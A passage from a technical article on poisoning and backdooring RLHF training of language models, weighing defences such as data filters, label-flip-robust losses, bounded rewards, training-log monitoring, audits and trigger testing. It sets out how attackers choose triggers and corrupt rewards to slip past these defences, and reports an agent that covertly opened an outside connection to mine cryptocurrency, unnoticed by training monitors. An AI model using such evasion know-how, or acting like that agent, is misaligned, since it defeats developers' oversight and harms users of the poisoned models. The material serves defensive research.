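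REFORM might even strengthen the backdoor, because it assumes the preference labels are correct. If a poisoned pair is among the 5% it selects, it treats the harmful answer as the good one, generates variations of it that the reward model scores too low, and trains the reward model to score them higher. ARA has a similar weakness, since its examples of genuine answers come from the preference data. Beigi and colleagues check those examples against separate measures of quality, which could catch some poisoned ones, but they warn that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

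An ensemble trained on one poisoned dataset will probably learn the same backdoor in every member. If only one member is corrupt, perhaps because it came from a malicious supplier, the cautious rules protect against it overrating bad answers, but they let it block good ones by underrating them. Suppose that four honest reward models give a refusal 2 points and a harmful answer −2, and that the corrupt one scores only the refusal wrongly. Under the worst-case rule, the harmful answer wins if the corrupt model lowers its score for the refusal by just over 4 points. The uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda=0.5$ requires a reduction of about 6 points, and the mean requires more than 20.

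Hardening is more likely to work against a poisoned bias that needs no trigger, such as RankPoison's preference for long answers. That bias affects almost every prompt, so a search would soon find it. ARA did shorten summaries, but the reward model in that experiment had not learned its bias from deliberately falsified labels. If false labels consistently favour long answers, ARA treats length as part of the genuine preference, and the Auditor may not flag it.

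## How can tampering be filtered out, limited or noticed?

Hardened reward models do little against a backdoor in the preference data, so developers need other defences. They can screen the data before training, limit each reward during training, monitor the run and test the finished model. Bounded rewards have stopped PPO from exploiting a reward model, but those experiments involved no deliberate attacker. Even in studies of deliberate attacks, few attackers know about the defence, so developers usually have to infer from its design how well it would work against an attacker who does.

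### Screening the preference data

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several filters, most of them developed for image classifiers, on preference data with 5% poisoned pairs. They trained their models with DPO, so the results are only indirect evidence about PPO.

The spectral filter finds the direction in which the model's internal representations of the training examples vary most. In image classifiers, poisoned examples tend to lie at the extreme end of this direction. In Mistral 7B, poisoned and clean pairs overlapped, so discarding the most extreme 10% left most of the poisoned pairs in the data.

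The gradient filter groups examples by the gradients they produce in the last layer and drops small, isolated groups. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the groups of mostly poisoned pairs contained only one to five pairs each, too few to matter.

The high-loss filter discards the 10% of pairs that the model fits worst, on the theory that false labels are hard to learn because they contradict the honest ones. It also missed most of the poisoned pairs, probably because no honest pair contradicts a false label that comes with a trigger.

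Discarding the pairs with the lowest loss worked better in one case, removing about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had chosen the pairs that a clean model ranked most confidently. If 50 of 1,000 pairs are poisoned and the filter removes 100 pairs, including 30 poisoned ones, 20 of the remaining 900 are still poisoned, or 2.2%. That is more than four times the share that was enough to poison DPO after five passes over the data.

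An attacker who knows about this filter can poison random pairs, most of which the filter missed. This does little to weaken an attack on PPO, since Rando and Tramèr gained no clear advantage from choosing extreme pairs.

*SAFER* (2025) screens preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features help identify the preference pairs that most influence a reward model's treatment of safety. Developers can use this analysis to clean a dataset, but an attacker with access to the data could use it to choose which labels to corrupt.

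### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Developers can also keep all the data and change the loss. If annotators reverse a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels at random, this correction makes the average loss equal to the loss on the true labels:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_c\succ y_r)-\varepsilon\,\ell(y_r\succ y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the stated preference. The correction works only if errors are equally likely on every pair. Real disagreement does not fully fit that assumption, since *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes it partly to systematic differences between annotators. A backdoor violates the assumption completely, because all the labels on triggered prompts are false and the others are mostly honest. For a pair whose two answers have equal scores, the correction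 at $\varepsilon=0.05$ increases the gradient from 0.50 to about 0.56, so it slightly strengthens the effect of the attacker's labels along with that of the honest ones.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a version of DPO for labels that an attacker deliberately flips. It analyses a simplified policy that represents each answer by a fixed list of features. If $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$, flipping the label changes that pair's gradient by $\beta d_i$, regardless of what the model has learned so far. The length of this vector, $s_i=\beta\|d_i\|$, is the same whether the label is true or false, so the developer can calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are correct.

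Their method, Trim-K, discards the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$, where $K$ is the greatest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The guarantee for Trim-K covers every possible set of up to $K$ flips, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the method. If $N$ is the number of pairs, $\delta$ is the largest $s_i$ left after trimming and $S$ is the sum of the discarded $s_i$, the average gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

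$$\frac{K\delta+S}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The first term bounds the harm from discarding honest pairs, and the second bounds the harm from flips that remain after trimming. Without a defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $S/N$, which is always less than the sum of these two terms. Trimming may do better in practice, because the harm from discarding pairs can be far below its bound, but the formula doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing.

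In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 pairs (30%) from a public dataset and measured each policy's KL divergence from one trained on the clean data. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest $s_i$, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case for the defence, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K discards. An informed attacker would flip the next 48,000 pairs in the ranking, and false labels would then make up 43% of the 112,000 pairs left after trimming.

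A second attack chose its flips to move the model toward a particular policy. Against this attack, trimming combined with a penalty on distance from the starting point gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The developer also has to guess $K$, and loses the guarantee if the guess is too low or discards honest data unnecessarily if it is too high.

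The same calculation of $s_i$ would work for a reward model with fixed features, such as the one Kusaka and colleagues analyzed. But Yang and colleagues tested only DPO, so there is no evidence yet that trimming would protect a policy trained with PPO.

### Separating prompts, labels and PPO data

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, but they didn't test this. Anthropic's researchers didn't test it either when they collected the dataset, because a single annotator per prompt had given good results.

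Sending prompts to random annotators for labelling should help, as a rough calculation shows. If 5% of annotators are malicious, then in a dataset of 42,500 pairs they write about 2,125 triggered prompts but label only about 106 of them. Honest annotators label the other 2,019, which teaches the reward model to ignore the trigger.

Using different prompts for reward modelling and PPO would keep an artificial trigger out of the PPO stage, but Rando and Tramèr did not test this.

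An attacker can get around both measures with a trigger that other people's prompts already contain. The question word in the RankPoison experiment was such a trigger, and planting it required only false labels. Lai and colleagues show that an attacker can find suitable phrases without seeing the developer's data, by using public training datasets instead. They compared nine phrases on Qwen3-8B. With phrases from standard task instructions, the model called the attacker's server on 94–95% of prompts that contained the phrase and 0–18% of those that didn't. Phrases typical of medical questions were less selective: the model called the server on 28–29% of prompts that lacked them.

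Separation is still worthwhile because it forces the attacker to use a common phrase as the trigger. Honest pairs also contain such phrases, and ordinary tests are more likely to include them.

### Bounding the reward

During training, developers can limit how much any score influences the update. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare an answer's score with the scores of $M$ reference answers to the same prompt, which the fine-tuned starting model wrote. PPO then receives

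$$r_{\text{RL}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{(m)})\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to that reference answer, hence the method's name, Preference as Reward (PAR). The reward lies between 0 and 1. It starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and the curve flattens as the answers improve. An answer that scores 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 10 points above gets 0.99995, so the policy gains almost nothing from extreme scores.

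In their first experiments, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for length.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 |
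| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipping limits that failed followed the running mean, so they probably rose as the policy earned higher scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking. A limit on the reward therefore needs to stay fixed while the policy improves.

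PAR also prevented collapse in larger models trained on Anthropic's preference data. With raw scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed too. With PAR, the Llama model's win rate stayed above 60%. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Two of the researchers manually judged 200 comparisons from a PAR run. Their judgments gave win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the automated judge's 68.5%.

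Fu and colleagues found that PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO, which supports their view that PAR helps mainly by keeping the value model stable. They prove that the variance of the returns is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is a million for their $\gamma$ of 0.999. Because the score arrives only at the end and lies between 0 and 1, the variance can't in fact exceed 0.25. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

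#### PAR against a deliberate attacker

Fu and colleagues did not test PAR on a poisoned reward model, but PAR's formula implies that a single forged score of 50 would count as 1 at most. If a corrupted reward model added the same bonus to every answer, the subtraction in the formula would remove the bonus.

Applying a sigmoid to the difference between an answer's reward and a reference answer's reward would not remove a backdoor, but it would make the KL penalty far more effective against it. Suppose a corrupted reward model gives compliance 2 points and a refusal −2 when the trigger is present. If the reference answers are refusals, another refusal earns 0.5 after the sigmoid and compliance earns 0.98. At $\beta=0.1$, this gap of 0.48 multiplies the odds of compliance by about 124 at the optimum, which would raise compliance from 0.01% of answers to about 1.2%. The raw gap of 4 points would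 make compliance nearly universal.

But PAR also shrinks the rewards for honest improvements, so developers will want a smaller $\beta$. Fu and colleagues used 0.005 in the first experiments, and at that value a gap of 0.48 is again more than enough for the backdoor to take over.

An attacker can also tamper with the reference scores. If someone lowers all the reference scores for a prompt by 20 points, every answer to that prompt earns a reward of almost exactly 1, and the policy learns almost nothing from it. With ten references, forging one score can change the reward by at most 0.1. A single reference worked well without an attack, but ten are safer when someone may forge individual scores.

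### Online feedback with a bounded attacker

Some systems collect new human comparisons while the policy trains. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, propose a defence for this setting. Their algorithm asks for $m$ comparisons between a new piece of behaviour and a fixed reference, then converts the share of wins $\bar o$ into a reward. An attacker can change at most $C$ of the $m$ results. To compensate, the algorithm raises the share of wins to

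$$o'=\bar o+\frac{C}{C+m}\,(1-\bar o).$$

With 100 comparisons and a budget of 10 false ones, it raises a 50% share to 54.5%. Behaviour that the attacker unfairly marked down is therefore more likely to be tried again.

Yang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability if $m$ is large enough. The attacker may know the method, provided that the budget holds. One condition on $m$ limits the attacker's share of the comparisons to

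$$\frac Cm\le\frac{\alpha\,\epsilon_0}{32\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ measures how complicated the reward function may be, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid and $\epsilon_0$ is the required precision.

In the simulation, a defended agent moving around an 11 by 11 grid chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as an undefended agent without an attack. But the settings, $d=605$, $\alpha=0.196$ and $\epsilon_0=0.0025$, allow the attacker to change fewer than one comparison in a million. They also imply about 8 trillion simulated comparisons for each piece of behaviour that the algorithm queries. An attack this weak would probably have failed against the undefended algorithm too, so the simulation is little evidence of the correction's value.

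In ordinary RLHF, a single annotator often judges each pair, so a dishonest annotator controls the result for that pair and the guarantee does not apply. The simulation also used a tabular planning algorithm, UCBVI, instead of PPO.

### Dropping failed scores

A reward server can time out or return text that the training program can't read. If the program records such a failure as zero, it trains on a false reward. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the unscored answer a placeholder with no reward, so that a failure can't look like a success, and then removes the answer before the update. The algorithm compares answers within a group, as GRPO does, but has no ratio clipping.

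The removal matters because one placeholder affects the whole group. Suppose 11 of 12 answers receive a reward of 0.5 and the twelfth gets a placeholder of 0. With the settings of Liu and colleagues, the failed answer has an advantage of −1.92 and each of the others has 0.17. The model would learn to avoid an ordinary answer because a server had crashed. Once the program removes the placeholder, the group produces no update because the remaining rewards are all equal. In PPO, a false zero would also distort the value model's training.

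Liu and colleagues tested methods of judging answers, but not the effect of dropping failures. An attacker who knows that failures are dropped could make the server fail on answers that compete with a planted behaviour, so that training includes fewer examples that counter it. Developers should therefore record which answers fail and stop the run if failures cluster around one kind of answer. When the policy causes the failure, for example by omitting an answer's end marker, a fixed penalty like Huang and colleagues' is more suitable.

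### What the logs can reveal

The average reward is a poor warning sign. When basic PPO collapsed in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly. Other measurements revealed the problem. Answers grew longer, the KL divergence changed markedly, and the rewards developed a long tail of unusual scores. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the text it writes, fell because the policy had settled into a fixed pattern.

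The clip fraction, the share of tokens to which clipping applies, can expose false data from rollout machines. At the first update of each round, the probability ratio $\rho$ should be 1, so the clip fraction should be zero. If the program uses the token probabilities that a rollout machine reports, a clip fraction above zero at that update means that some of them don't match the learner's. An attacker could choose false probabilities that keep $\rho$ within the clipping range, so comparing reported and recalculated probabilities directly is a stricter check.

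Because a backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes the average KL divergence, developers should also log the largest divergences on individual prompts.

For agents, the most useful records are the tools they call and the addresses they contact. In Lai and colleagues' run with Qwen3-8B, the advantage of answers that called the attacker's server rose before those calls became common. Tracking advantages separately for each address might therefore give a warning before many training questions have leaked.

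Lai and colleagues also describe a case without an attacker, in which Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection to the outside and used graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning. The monitoring of the training run missed this, but the cloud service's firewall detected it.

The table shows which measurements are most likely to reveal each attack. The entries for forged rewards, false probabilities and altered software follow from how PPO computes its updates. The other entries are also based on the experiments described earlier, some of which used GRPO.

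| Attack or failure | Most likely to reveal it | Can look normal |
|---|---|---|
| One very large forged reward | Largest reward in the batch; standard deviation of rewards | Average KL divergence; answer length |
| False probabilities from a rollout machine | Clip fraction at the first update; recalculated probabilities | Rewards; answer length |
| Poisoned labels that favour long answers | Answer length | Average reward |
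| Poisoned labels with a trigger | KL divergence and content of individual answers | All averages, if the trigger is rare |
| Poisoned prompts in RLVR | Harmful text in individual prompts and answers | Reward and accuracy |
| Planted calls to a server | Tool calls and network connections | Reward and accuracy, which improve |
| Reward hacking by the policy | Answer length, perplexity and KL divergence | Average reward and training loss |
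| Altered training software | Scores recalculated on a separate machine | Everything the software logs |

### What no log can settle

Even a complete and accurate log isn't enough to tell whether the rewards were deserved. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two situations with the same checker, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution in both situations. Any monitor that uses only these records will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both.

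They also prove that no correction based on the log alone can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without losing correct ones. These proofs assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and that the log contains no other information about correctness. The detection result holds for any fixed training algorithm, including PPO. It probably extends to a poisoned reward model, because the log doesn't record whether a preference is genuine or planted.

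The missing information has to come from outside, for example from a person who reads an answer and sees that it is wrong. Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the training. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the checker's false rewards, it makes wrong answers that the checker accepts less likely and correct answers more likely. In their experiment with a language model, correctness fell while the reward rose. The correction reversed this decline, although the auditors checked only some of the answers.

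A small random audit is enough to find errors that are common, but an informed attacker would restrict the bad behaviour to rare prompts.

### Testing the finished model

Scores on ordinary benchmarks can look normal after a successful attack. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers with a negative attitude toward AI. After DPO training, two models expressed this attitude more often on new prompts, yet both scored better on the benchmark for the preference data than before training. A developer who chose datasets by benchmark results could easily have kept the poisoned one.

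Random sampling fails against an unknown trigger for a simple reason. If a share $q$ of test prompts contains the trigger and the model then misbehaves with probability $s$, the chance of seeing the behaviour in $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-qs)^n.$$

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and always works, a tester needs about 3 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing its effect at least once. If the trigger occurs in 1% of prompts and works 30% of the time, about 1,000 answers are enough, but the tester still has to recognise the behaviour.

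An attack that works through PPO normally needs its trigger to occur in the PPO prompts, so developers can test for it by running the finished model on those prompts. If 1% of them contain the trigger, a random sample of 300 will include at least one triggered prompt with a probability of 95%. In a harmlessness dataset, an answer that complies would stand out among the refusals. Rando and Tramèr did not try this, and it wouldn't expose a backdoor from an earlier stage whose trigger never appears in the PPO data. The test software matters too, as the tool-dependent version of Syros and colleagues' backdoor showed.

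Backdoors with broad triggers are easier to find by testing the model but harder to find by searching the training data. The backdoor that Dutta and colleagues planted responds to many angry phrases, so a search for one repeated string could miss it, but a tester who happened to write angry requests would set it off. Guo and colleagues' long trigger, by contrast, is easy to spot in the training data but very unlikely to appear in a test by chance.

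Researchers have automated the search for triggers in simpler reinforcement-learning agents. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats the search as a planning problem, looking for a sequence of an opponent's actions that minimises the suspected agent's reward. A similar search on a language model would face far more possible sequences and would need a measure of bad behaviour. If that measure counted only harmful answers, the search would miss a planted preference for a brand.

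*BehaviorGuard* (2026) avoids the search. It found that backdoored agents choose slightly unusual actions even when the trigger is absent, and it uses this shift to detect and suppress the backdoor while the agent runs. Language models may show a similar shift, since some of Rando and Tramèr's most heavily poisoned policies answered ordinary prompts with only an ellipsis. But an attacker who knows about the detector could train the backdoored agent to act normally when the trigger is absent, and *BehaviorGuard* leaves such attackers to future work.
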